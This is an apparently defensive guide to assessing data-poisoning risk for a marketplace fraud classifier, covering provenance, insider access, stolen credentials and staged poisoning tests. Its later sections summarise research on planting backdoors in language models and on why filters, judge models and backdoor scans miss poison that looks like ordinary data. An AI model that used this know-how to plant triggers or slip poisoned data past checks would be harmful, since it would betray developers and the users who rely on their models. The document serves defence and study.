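In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommended using all three mechanisms together. Under their guidance, an organisation signs each dataset when it arrives, and anyone who later revises the data signs the revision. A signed, append-only database records the data's history, so that no single person can alter the data unnoticed. The agencies also recommend signature methods that are expected to withstand future quantum computers.

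Before each training run, the team checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise abandoning the run and auditing the whole database for changes. The marketplace could automate the check and run it nightly at little cost. Because an audit could take days, the marketplace would also have to decide in advance whether to keep the old classifier in service during one.

The agencies want fresh validation whenever user feedback enters a model, and they want the feedback to meet the same security standards as the original training data. The second is their most demanding recommendation for the marketplace, because moderators can't examine 16,000 reports a day. The marketplace would have to rely on automated checks and small samples.

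The guidance on telling poisoning from data drift (ordinary change in the data over time) is less convincing. The agencies consider slow changes more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. That may be true on average, but the Boiling Frog experiments showed that an attacker can deliberately poison data gradually. Provenance is a better clue. Drift is the more likely explanation if reports about phones have changed in the same way across thousands of long-standing accounts, but somebody should investigate if the change comes from 50 accounts that all opened last month.

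### Scraped and streaming data

Some of these recommendations are hard to apply to scraped pages. A developer can check a published dataset against its publisher's hash, but a web crawl has no original version to compare with, as CISA acknowledges. Hashing each page on arrival lets the developer check later that nobody has altered the stored copy, but it can't reveal whether an attacker altered the page before the download. If a second download differs from the first, that doesn't prove tampering, because legitimate websites change too. Datasets that consist of web addresses have the same problem unless the publisher supplies hashes of the content.

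The agencies conclude that an organisation without the resources to check web-crawled data shouldn't use it until some way of establishing trust exists. Few developers of large language models are likely to follow this advice, since they depend on such data. The advice is more realistic for a hospital or bank that is training a small model and may be able to manage with a few known sources.

Signing is also awkward when the contributors are members of the public, because the marketplace can't expect its users to look after private keys. Its server can sign each report on arrival instead, but this proves only that the report came through a particular account. A continuous stream never produces a finished file to hash. The team can close a batch every hour, hash it and log the hash, but the newest records then have to wait up to an hour.

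Storage can also be a problem. The joint guidance calls for a new entry each time somebody permanently changes an item, for example by cropping or flipping an image. A team that makes five variants of each picture will store six times as many pictures. To save space, the team can keep the original, the version of the program and its settings, and recreate the variants when somebody needs them. This works only if the program gives the same result each time, which the assessors should test. OpenSSF advises against ever deleting or replacing the original data, but privacy law or a contract may require deletion. The log should then at least show what the team deleted and when.

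A team can limit how far data of doubtful origin spreads. OpenSSF suggests labelling each source with a trust level and keeping cleaning jobs from mixing high-trust and low-trust data. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), Australia's cyber agency and seven other countries' agencies revised guidance in March 2026 to include quarantining and testing AI data before full adoption. For the marketplace, the five-day hold on user reports would serve as a simple quarantine.

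### Tracing backward and forward

Two drills show whether the provenance records work. The first goes backward from a model to its sources.

1. Use a random-number generator to choose 300 records from the training manifest of the live model. The pipeline owner shouldn't choose them.
2. Start the clock. For each record, find the original submission, the contributors, the time and the approver.
3. Apply the recorded transformations to the original and check that the result matches the record used in training.
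4. Stop the clock, and list the failures by channel.

At the marketplace, a typical sample of 300 records would contain 240 user reports, 39 moderators' decisions, 15 records from the purchased feed and six automatic closures. Suppose the team can trace all the user reports and moderators' decisions to their source, but can trace the feed records only as far as the supplier's delivery and the closures only to a program without an owner. The team has traced 279 of the 300, or 93%. The assessors should take an extra sample from each small channel, because six closures are too few to learn much from.

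If the assessors can trace all 300, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the window is untraceable. They should also check how long each trace takes. An average of ten seconds suggests that the systems are properly linked, while an average of 20 minutes, or 100 hours for the whole sample, means that somebody is searching old logs by hand.

The second drill starts with a bad source and traces its data forward. The team picks one account and pretends that all its reports were false. It then lists the account's records, the dataset versions that contained them and every model trained on those versions, including experiments and copies in other departments. For this, OpenSSF recommends GUAC, a tool that links data sources to models and can show which models need retraining when a source turns out to be malicious.

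Suppose the account filed reports for five days. The last day's reports stayed in the training window for seven nights, so 11 nightly models learned from the account. The search should also cover later models, because the marketplace used these 11 models' verdicts to label about 4,400 automatic closures and put the closures into later training sets. The models trained on those sets then labelled more closures. The labels may be good, but the team can't show that the false reports didn't influence them. The cycle continues until the marketplace stops training on closures, which is another reason to leave them out.

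The forward trace should take less than a day, or the marketplace will release another affected model before the team finishes listing the earlier ones.

### How much a sample can find

A random sample can also turn up poisoned records. If a fraction *p* of the data is poisoned, the chance that a sample of *n* records contains at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the example attack, 0.99% of the records in the window are false. A sample of 300 contains at least one of them about 95% of the time, and three on average.

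The same sample is almost useless for detecting a small attack on a large dataset. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents, the number in the backdoor research mentioned earlier, among 10 million. A sample of 300 has about a 0.75% chance of including at least one of them, and the team would need to examine about 120,000 documents to raise that chance to 95%.

| Poisoned records | Share | Chance of at least one in 300 | Sample needed for 95% |
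|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 in 141,400 | 0.99% | 95% | about 300 |
| 250 in 10 million | 0.0025% | 0.75% | about 120,000 |

Sampling a poisoned record only helps if a reviewer recognises it. If reviewers recognise one false report in five, the effective share of poisoned records in the marketplace's window falls to 0.2%, and the chance that a 300-record sample catches the attack falls from 95% to about 45%. If 2% of honest users' reports are also wrong, the 240 reports in the sample will include about five honest mistakes and three deliberately false reports, with nothing obvious to tell them apart.

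The backward trace would not expose the attacker either. *Certified defenses for data poisoning attacks* (2017) points out that an attacker can add malicious data to a system trained on user data "simply by creating a user account". Each false report passes because it leads back to a real account, with a correct time and an unbroken history, so a marketplace could score 100% on the drill during an attack.

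Provenance becomes more useful once someone has identified one false report, because the team can retrieve the account's other records, up to 40. It can then look for accounts with the same device or sign-up date. The attacker needs about 55 accounts over the week, and finding a few may lead to the rest.

### Testing each source's effect on the model

Provenance can also help catch poisoning before release. At IBM Research in 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed judging data in groups. Their method has four steps:

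1. Group the untrusted records by something the attacker can't easily fake, such as the device or account they came from.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another without the first group.
3. Compare the two on a trusted test set. If the model without the group does better, discard the group.
4. Repeat with the next group.

Removing one false record seldom changes a model enough to measure, but removing a whole group of records may. Testing groups also takes far fewer training runs than testing every record separately.

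For organisations without a trusted test set, Baracaldo and colleagues randomly split each group's records evenly between training and evaluation. When they test a group, they remove its records from both halves, because otherwise a bad source's own records would be used to judge it. In a small simulation, removing the poison from the training half alone improved the model but lowered its measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because false records remained in the evaluation half. Removing those too raised it to 93%. They tested this version of the method only in that simulation.

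They tested the version with a trusted set more fully, using simulated devices. The compromised devices sent only poisoned records, and the rest sent only honest ones. The table gives the final model's average accuracy when each device supplied 50 records.

| Devices compromised | No defence | Filtering by device | Testing records one at a time | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% | 93.1% |
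| 20% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% | 92.6% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% | 91.4% |

Filtering by device was a clear improvement at 20% and 30%, but at 10% it did worse than no defence. This was probably because it discarded honest devices, a mistake that does more harm as the groups get larger. In another experiment, which varied the size of the trusted set, filtering was no better than doing nothing until the team had at least 120 trusted records, and it came close to perfect removal at 280.

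The marketplace would have trouble using this method account by account. A false account supplies at most 40 of the 141,400 records, and removing 40 records would hardly affect the classifier. The method discards a group after even a tiny fall in accuracy, so it could discard many honest accounts by chance. It would also be slow. If honest users file two reports a week on average, the window contains reports from 56,000 accounts, and the marketplace would have to train at least that many models every night.

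Grouping accounts by sign-up week would be more practical, because it would put many of the attacker's accounts together and need perhaps a few hundred training runs. An attacker could respond by spreading sign-ups over several months. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion, the marketplace's concern here, for later work. They also considered only attackers who want to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged would pass the comparison even with perfect grouping.

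### Signing datasets and models

In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) describe VAMP, which they adapted from a system for authenticating news photographs and video. VAMP checks that the data, software and model are the ones their creators signed, instead of trying to recognise bad data.

In VAMP, each dataset, program and model has a manifest, a small file containing its description and hashes. The creator signs the manifest, and the person training a model checks the signatures and hashes before starting. The new model then gets its own manifest, which points to the manifests of its training data. If somebody fine-tunes the model, the next manifest points to the original model, so a user can follow the chain back to the first dataset. For large datasets, VAMP can hash the data in pieces and check each piece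 as training proceeds.

The manifests can also go into a shared ledger. Stokes and colleagues explain that a signature's date may depend on the signer's clock, which an attacker could set to the wrong time. The ledger preserves the order of publication, so it would be hard to pass off a dataset altered in June as the one used in March.

This would stop somebody from swapping a dataset between its publisher and its user, a realistic danger because many public datasets offer little more than an old-fashioned hash on a website. But the paper's title overstates what VAMP can do, since the system can't prevent poisoning that happens before the creator signs, including every false report at the marketplace. Stokes and colleagues also assume that the computers, the software tools and the organisations that issue certificates are secure, which an assessor can't assume about a company whose engineers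 share an administrator password.

Some publishers now routinely sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using a specification from OpenSSF. Anotherho option is Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training job gets a certificate tied to its identity and valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature goes into a log, so the company can notice if a dishonest employee signs a model in its name, provided someone monitors the log.

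Dataset signing is less developed. HiddenLayer, a security company, says the OpenSSF project hopes to add dataset integrity. In a 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes signed statements about training data, but this is one person's proposal and not a standard. However, Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* notes that a model's signed manifest can already carry information about its datasets. The marketplace could add the hash of each night's training set to the manifest to link every model to its data.

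A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in software. In May 2026 the G7's cybersecurity agencies published the minimum contents of an SBOM for AI. According to Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems*, the G7 document's section on datasets covers their provenance, content, statistical properties, sensitivity and licences, along with the tools used to create or modify them. ANSSI, the French agency, expects the document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

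Such a list would be most useful for the purchased feed, because the marketplace could ask the supplier for one and learn whether the listings come from a public form. It would help much less with user reports, since it describes whole datasets. An entry such as "user reports, seven days" would be accurate, but the marketplace would still need its own records to find out which account sent each report.

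## Checking who inside can change data, labels and models

A marketplace user who files a false report adds one bad record to the training data. A moderator, or an intruder with one moderator's password, could do far more damage, because the moderators' tool lets any moderator change the label on any record, including user reports and listings from the purchased feed. Each moderator makes about 910 of the decisions in a seven-day window but could relabel all 140,000 records in it.

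### Listing everyone with write access

The assessors should begin with the things an attacker might change, because a staff list leaves out many of the accounts that can change them. For each one, the security engineer exports the current permissions and replaces every group with the names of its members. The result should include contractors, suppliers, people who have left and service accounts, which are the accounts that programs use to log in. The engineer then compares these effective permissions, the ones the system actually enforces, with the documented ones. For the marketplace, the comparison might look like this:

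| What could change | Documented write access | Effective write access |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Report service, feed import program | Also the feed supplier, outside its own folder |
| Labels | Moderators, for listings assigned to them | All 20 moderators, for any record, and two who have left |
| Prepared sets | Cleaning job | Also the training job and four data scientists |
| Pipeline code | Five engineers, after a colleague's review | The same five, who can skip the review |
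| Schedule | Pipeline owner | All 14 engineers |
| Evaluation data | One data scientist | All four data scientists |
| Model store | Release job | Also anyone with the storage account's key |

Permissions attached to people are the easiest to find, but a storage key works for whoever holds it. Microsoft warns that anyone with an Azure storage account's key effectively has access to all its data, and recommends switching off key access. If the marketplace can't do that yet, the assessors should locate copies of the key and count everyone who can read them.

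Write access can also be indirect. An engineer who can't open the label store may be able to edit the cleaning program, which can change every label that passes through it. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of a user who has few rights in the dataset storage system but can still manipulate which model goes live because they have extensive rights in the software release system. Control over the training schedule matters for similar reasons. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends restricting who can start or modify a training run.

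Service accounts often have more access than they need because teams don't want jobs to fail overnight. In a draft on predictive systems, such as the marketplace's classifier, NIST (2026) applies the principle of least privilege to programs as well as people, which means each gets only the access its work requires. NIST suggests giving every training pipeline its own identity and limiting service accounts to specific datasets and models. If the cleaning and training jobs share an account, the log can't show which of them changed a record.

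### Why evaluation data needs separate protection

Anyone who can change both the training data and the test set can hide the damage from the release gate. Suppose an insider wants the classifier to accept a certain phone scam as genuine. The trusted test set of 5,000 listings contains 100 examples of the scam, and last night's model caught 90 of them. The insider relabels the scam as genuine in the training data, and tonight's model catches only 15. The 75 additional misses lower accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, so a gate with a limit of 0.2 points blocks the release.

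But if the insider also relabels the 100 test listings as genuine, the gate counts the 85 missed scams as correct answers. Measured accuracy then falls by only 0.1 points (five listings), so the model goes live.

The altered test set also makes the repair harder. A clean model that catches 90 of the 100 scams is now scored as correct on only 10, 75 fewer than the poisoned model, so the gate blocks it. The team can detect the change by rerunning an old model on the test set. The score should stay the same if neither the model nor the test set has changed, but here it would be 1.6 points lower. Checking the test set's hash before each evaluation is quicker.

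*NIST SP 800-218A*, a set of secure development practices for generative AI, gives high priority to protecting both training and testing data from unauthorised changes. The way to do this is to separate duties so that nobody can both make a change and alter the check that should catch it. All four of the marketplace's data scientists can currently do both. Because the team is so small, it may be easiest to give control of the test set to someone outside it, such as the security engineer.

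### What a stolen login can reach

In January 2025, Hawkins and Thompson of X-Force Red, an IBM team that attacks clients' systems with their permission, published *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*. The paper examines what an attacker who has already stolen a valid password, key or access token could do on Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Companies use these MLOps platforms to store data, train models and release them. Attackers can find login details in shared files and public code, or obtain them by tricking an employee. A compromised user's access could then be enough to copy private datasets and trained models or to poison training data.

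*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), an academic survey, describes MLOps platforms as vulnerable to attackers with valid credentials. This is a little unfair, since almost any system grants access to someone with a valid login. The research is more useful as evidence of how much a single data scientist's account can access.

A follow-up later that year covered Amazon SageMaker and MLflow, a program for tracking models, as well as Azure. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes a notebook (a document in which data scientists write and run code) that contained the MLflow password in plain text. Machines that run training jobs also often hold credentials for other systems.

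In the SageMaker case Hawkins describes, an attacker could replace a stored model using an account with write access to the underlying storage but only read access to SageMaker. An assessor who checked only SageMaker's permissions would have considered that account harmless. Hawkins reports that his team has carried out these attacks in exercises for clients, but he doesn't say how often they succeeded.

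Most of the recommendations are ordinary security measures. Hawkins and Thompson advise companies to require a second login factor, limit each account to its role and log who accesses data. They also recommend changing BigML's keys often, because the keys never expire. Hawkins recommends protecting machine-learning staff as carefully as database administrators, preferably with a separate account for training systems. He also provides searches that flag an account that lists the models, downloads one and uploads a replacement within a day. A data scientist might do the same during normal work, so the marketplace would need to learn what activity is normal before relying on the alerts.

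### The storage link that Microsoft published

Some write access doesn't appear in any list of permissions. In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers posted a link on GitHub, a site for sharing code, for downloading their image-recognition models. The link contained a SAS token, a signed code that gives its holder access to files in Azure storage. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the token covered the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. It also granted full control, so anyone with the link could have overwritten the models that other researchers were downloading.

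The token was due to expire in October 2021, but somebody extended it to 2051. The cloud-security company Wiz reported the token on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days later, almost three years after it was published.

The private files included backups of two former employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft (2023) concluded that the incident had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, although Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services in the backups. The case is evidence that someone could have poisoned a model, but neither company reported that anyone had altered one.

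An administrator would have struggled to find the token, because the storage account looked private and the researcher's own computer created the token without leaving a record in Azure. Microsoft's scanner found the published link, but the result was wrongly dismissed as a false positive.

Azure can now limit how long such tokens last, but by default it only logs tokens that exceed the limit and still lets them work, according to Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*. An assessor should check that the owner has changed the setting from "Log" to "Block".

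### Testing the permissions

The exported permissions are good evidence, but they can miss keys, links and software faults. Four tests, all run with the owner's written consent, help to find these.

The first test is a harmless write that should fail. From an account with a moderator's role, the testers try to relabel a test listing assigned to someone else and add an empty file to the model store. They should try each write through both the programming interface and the normal screen, because some systems hide a button without blocking the action behind it. They should then look in the store itself, since an error message doesn't prove that nothing changed. They should also make the same write from an account that is allowed to make it. If that fails too, the cause may be a typing mistake or a broken connection.

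Next, the security engineer searches for passwords and keys in notebooks, job logs and code, including old versions of the code. Notebooks need particular care because they save each command's output, which can still contain a password after somebody has deleted it from the code. The testers can plant a fake key to see whether the company's own scanner finds it. If they find a real key, they shouldn't try it out, but should report it so the owner can cancel it. Microsoft's scanner found the published token but nobody acted on the alert, so the assessors should also review a sample of alerts that the owner has dismissed.

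A tester checks whether storage is reachable from the internet by trying to open a dummy file from outside the company's network without logging in. Microsoft advises against exposing machine-learning data to the internet at all. The storage account in the 2023 case would probably have passed this test because outsiders needed the link, so the assessors should also look for shared links. Azure's storage logs can help find them, but Wiz notes that the logs show only tokens in active use and that logging costs extra.

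The last test checks whether a change raises an alert that somebody reads. OWASP suggests watching for changes to data outside office hours, so a tester could alter a dummy file in the test-set folder on a Saturday evening. Only the person with authority to stop the test should know in advance. The marketplace passes if somebody on duty asks about the change before the next model goes live at 5:00. If nobody sees the alert until Monday morning, two more models will already have gone live. The testers should also try to delete the log entry for their change, using a dummy log if necessary, because an insider who can erase the log can hide the change. RAND recommends keeping backups of logs in a form that nobody can alter.

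### Controls and what they cost

The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) finds that existing practices such as access control and monitoring could reduce many risks to AI data but don't adequately cover filtering out poisoned training data. For the marketplace, better permissions would limit what moderators and engineers can change, but the 16,000 user reports a day would need other defences.

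Microsoft advises separating development from production, so that development accounts have no access to production databases and production accounts have no access to development ones. This stops an experiment, or an intruder on a data scientist's laptop, from changing the live training data. Separation is harder in machine learning than in ordinary software development, where programmers can often use invented data. OWASP points out that data scientists need real data to train a model, so the development environment needs strong protection too. The marketplace would also have to pay for a second copy of its data, and urgent repairs would take longer.

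**Two-person approval.** Requiring a second moderator to approve only changes to existing labels would take much less time than requiring approval for every label. At two minutes each, checking all 2,600 daily decisions would take 87 hours. If moderators correct 60 labels a day, checking only those changes would take two hours. The software should choose the second moderator at random so that a dishonest moderator can't send every change to a friend. It should also keep the old label so that a bad correction is easy to undo.

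Approval of corrections doesn't cover a moderator's own new decisions. For those, the marketplace could have a colleague recheck a random 5%, or 130 a day, which would take a little over four hours. If a moderator falsifies 50 decisions in a week, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. With 10 falsified decisions, it falls to 40%. Recording the disagreements for each moderator over several months helps to tell falsified decisions from honest mistakes.

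**Short-lived credentials** limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. Microsoft recommends that links containing SAS tokens expire within an hour. The marketplace's nightly run takes three hours, so its programs would have to request new credentials during the run, and a failed request could stop the release. Some tools need credentials that last longer. Microsoft says Azure File Sync, which keeps copies of files up to date, needs at least three days. Expiry also does little against a dishonest employee, who can log in again.

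**Read-only training jobs.** The training job needs to read the prepared set and save a new model, but it doesn't need to alter records, test data or earlier models. Restricting it to those two tasks limits the damage if somebody tampers with an outside software package it uses. It should save the model to a temporary area, and a separate release job should move the model to the model store once it has passed the gate. The main drawback is the engineering work, which takes a few days, especially if the training job has been correcting labels unnoticed as it runs.

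The marketplace should first address the moderators' permission to relabel any record, since it gives 20 people, plus two who have left, control over the whole training set. Closing the two old accounts takes minutes. Limiting the remaining moderators to their assigned listings may take longer, because the assessors must find out who relies on the wider permission. If supervisors use it to correct mistakes, they can keep it with two-person approval.

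## Testing whether a reachable amount of data would change the model

An attacker with 25 cheap accounts could put 1,400 false records into each of the marketplace's training windows, making up 0.99% of each window. To find out whether that would change the classifier, the assessors can look for similar published experiments or train a copy of the model on poisoned data and measure the effect. Published results can help them choose which attacks to test, but can't replace testing, because the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs varies widely with the model and the behaviour the attacker wants to cause.

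### The 250-document study

The best-known result comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, normally about 20 tokens per parameter. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained every combination with three random seeds, which control the chance elements of a training run.

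An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is high when a text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 for models of every size tested.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the documents had about the same effect on both. An assessor who tested only the smallest model and set a safe limit as a percentage of training text would have set it more than 20 times too high for the largest.

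In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. When the team taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number needed also depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model. Lowering the rate to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number from 20 to 90.

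The study tested only fairly harmless behaviours, gibberish and unexpected German, and its largest model was small by commercial standards. The 72 models went through only the first stage of training. In separate experiments, more training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, and 50 to 100 corrective examples weakened it a lot in GPT-3.5-turbo. However, those examples were German questions with English answers, and the people who chose them knew what the backdoor did, so a developer who didn't know would have trouble writing them.

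A 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put poisoned models through three clean stages of later training to make agents that run commands on a computer. The poison made up 0.1% of the original training text. The backdoors that survived later training varied a lot in strength. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, one kind of trigger produced the planted behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, while another kind did so on only 10.5%.

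The team also tried 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the 2025 study, with the weaker trigger. It worked on 1.4% of prompts, but on only 0.8% at 20 times that dose. The team attributed the lower rate at the higher dose to chance, since they had trained only one model at each of these doses. An assessor shouldn't treat 250 as the number of documents needed for every backdoor.

### Results stated as shares

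Older research often reported poisoning as a share of the data. For example, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues added 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000, or about 1%, and the open-source filter SpamBayes then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

The 1% figure is a little misleading because each attack message contained about 90,000 words. At 204 messages, or 2% of the set, the attack had 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, so it made up about 86% of the text. Assessors should therefore check whether a channel limits the length of each record as well as the number of records. The marketplace's cleaning program cuts each text to 500 words, which would weaken this kind of attack.

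For SpamBayes, the share matters because of how the filter scores words. Apart from a small correction for rare words, the score is

score = *s* / (*s* + *h*),

where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 suggests spam. Suppose a word appears in 10 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 1 of 5,000 spam messages, for a score of 0.09. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to 0.91. If the filter had ten times as much mail and the word were equally common, the same 101 messages would raise the score only to 0.53. The attacker would need about ten times as many to reach 0.91.

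Adding clean text may do little to dilute an attack on a language model if the trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training text, because no clean example contradicts what the model learns about the phrase from the poison. This may partly explain why Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents, rather than their proportion, mattered most.

Other attacks on language models do depend on the share of data that is poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on innocent-looking short answers that gave them a hidden preference for a subject such as Catholicism. With 40% of the examples poisoned, a mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000. Clean examples may offset a general preference more easily than a response to a rare trigger.

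Even two percentages may not be comparable, so assessors need to find out what each is a percentage of. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a success rate above 90% from poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The dataset had 4,500 of these examples among 24,500, so the 2% was 90 examples, or 0.37% of the whole. For preference data, in which people or programs mark the better of two answers, the paper reports the fraction of pairs whose preferred answer was switched.

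The same attack can also work differently on similar models. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One backdoor made the model classify harmful prompts as safe. At its strongest, it worked every time on three models but only 15% of the time on a fourth, which had 8 billion parameters. Results vary so much among language models that the marketplace can't safely use a figure from them for its fraud classifier.

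### Running a staged poisoning test

In a staged poisoning test, the team trains an isolated copy of the model on deliberately altered data. The marketplace could do it in eight steps:

1. Copy one seven-day window, the training code and its settings to a separate account that can't write to the live data or the model store. The owner's written permission should name the person who will delete the results.
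2. Choose a harmless target behaviour. Here, the false records will teach the classifier to mark genuine listings for a fictional brand of desk lamp as fraudulent. An attacker might want to do this to a rival seller, but no real seller uses the brand.
3. Put some honest data about the brand in the copy. The team changes the brand name in 1,000 genuine lamp listings and leaves their labels alone. Without these, the false records would be the classifier's only information about the brand, and poisoning would look too easy.
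4. Choose doses of 0, 350, 1,400 and 5,600 false records per window. The reachable volume is 1,400, so the other two poisoned doses are a quarter of it and four times as much. The team adds the records after the cleaning step, because the 1,400 already excludes reports that the filters would drop.
5. Add a second clean control with no false records but 1,400 extra lamp listings, correctly labelled. If these models also change, the cause may be the extra lamps and not the false labels.
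6. Train five models for each of the five conditions, using different random seeds.
7. Before training, decide what counts as success. The team will count how many of 500 unseen genuine listings for the brand each model marks as fraudulent. A dose succeeds if the average is at least 10 percentage points above the zero-dose average and every poisoned model makes more of these errors than every zero-dose model.
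8. Afterwards, delete the models, the altered data and any temporary copies, and keep the results and the hashes of the deleted models. Then search the live model store for those hashes and the live training manifest for the fictional brand, much as in the marker-record test.

Repeating the training matters because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. If the false records had no effect, the probability that all five poisoned models would rank above all five clean ones would be 1 in 252, compared with 1 in 20 for three of each. Choosing the success measure beforehand prevents the team from trying 20 measures and reporting the one that happened to change.

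The 25 training runs would take 75 hours on one machine, at three hours each. One run per model is enough because the marketplace trains from scratch on a window of data that a week-long attack has already filled. If a model instead continued training from the previous version, the team would have to repeat a series of updates for every seed and dose.

### Reading the results

The results in this table are invented:

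| False records | Share of all training data | Share of records about the brand | Genuine brand listings marked fraudulent, average (range) | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 2% (1–3%) | None |
| 0, plus 1,400 correct records | 0% | 0% | 2% (1–3%) | None |
| 350 | 0.25% | 26% | 5% (2–11%) | None |
| 1,400 | 0.99% | 58% | 38% (21–57%) | Down 0.1 points |
| 5,600 | 3.85% | 85% | 91% (86–95%) | Down 0.4 points |

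The zero-dose row gives the normal error rate, 2%. The extra correct records didn't change it, so having more lamps in the data isn't enough to cause the errors.

At 1,400 records, the attack meets both conditions for success. The average error rate is 36 points above normal, and even the least affected model makes far more errors than any clean one. The attack probably works because the false records, though less than 1% of all the training data, make up more than half of the data about this brand.

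Overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points, so a release gate that allows a fall of 0.2 points would let the poisoned model through. The same gate would block the models trained on 5,600 false records. A careful attacker might therefore do better with fewer records.

The result for 350 records is unclear. The average rises by three points, which doesn't meet the condition for success, but one of the five models made errors on 11% of the listings. A team that had trained only one model at this dose could have seen anything from no effect to a fairly worrying one. More seeds would help, and testing an extra dose of 700 records could help show where the effect becomes serious.

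The marketplace can also use the table to set a rough target for its controls. If it closed bad accounts after one day, $70 would buy an attacker 280 accepted records instead of the current 1,400. That is fewer than the smallest dose tested, though an attacker could spend more.

### When to skip the test, and what a null result leaves open

A staged test is worth running only if the result could change a decision. The marketplace would lose little by dropping the automatic closures, so it has little reason to test whether they are dangerous. It also doesn't need a test to decide that it should restrict the moderators' relabelling.

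For a large language model, training even one copy from scratch may cost too much. A company that only fine-tunes a model can test the fine-tuning stage. Testing a smaller model is cheaper but can understate the risk. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the same trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model and 13.1% in the smallest.

Suppose none of the marketplace's five models trained on 1,400 false records had met the target. The team should first look at the models trained on 5,600. If these didn't change either, the classifier may be resistant, or the false records may never have reached the training job.

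The five failures could also be due to chance. If a fraction *q* of training runs would produce an affected model, all five runs miss it with probability (1 − *q*)⁵. This falls to 5% only when *q* reaches about 45%, so the test can't rule out an attack that works on a third of runs. The marketplace trains a new model every night, so an attacker who succeeded in only one run in ten could expect an affected release about every ten nights.

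The attacker may also write better poison than the testers did. Nelson and colleagues found that a list of words from internet newsgroups did much more damage than a standard English dictionary, because it included slang and common misspellings. The test result also applies only to the version tested, since a new learning rate, a different model design or a drop in honest listings for the likely target could change it.

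### How well filters and backdoor scans perform

Owners who filter their data still need to test whether a reachable amount of poison would change the model, because filters in recent evaluations did well against crude poison but often failed when it resembled ordinary data.

Draganov and colleagues tested two filters, one that looked for unusual word frequencies and one that used a language model as a judge. On a standard backdoor dataset, where the poisoned examples contained an odd inserted word, both filters caught every poisoned example and wrongly flagged 0% and 6% of the clean ones, respectively. Against their own attack, neither filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack and its target. Having another model rewrite every answer weakened many of the attacks but didn't reliably stop them.

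Filters that flag high-perplexity examples can do worse than chance. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested one on three datasets, allowing it to flag up to 5% of the clean examples. It caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two. Flagging 5% of the examples at random would have caught more, because the poisoned examples tended to have lower perplexity than the clean ones.

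Nelson and colleagues tested each message by training a small filter with and without it. The test caught every message in their broad attack and wrongly flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it couldn't detect attack messages aimed at one future email, because the damage didn't show up in the mail they used for checking.

Backdoor scans examine the finished model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 candidate words and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. This result makes the method look better than it is, because the team had put the trigger on the candidate list and knew which behaviour to look for. Methods that tried to construct the trigger from scratch never found it.

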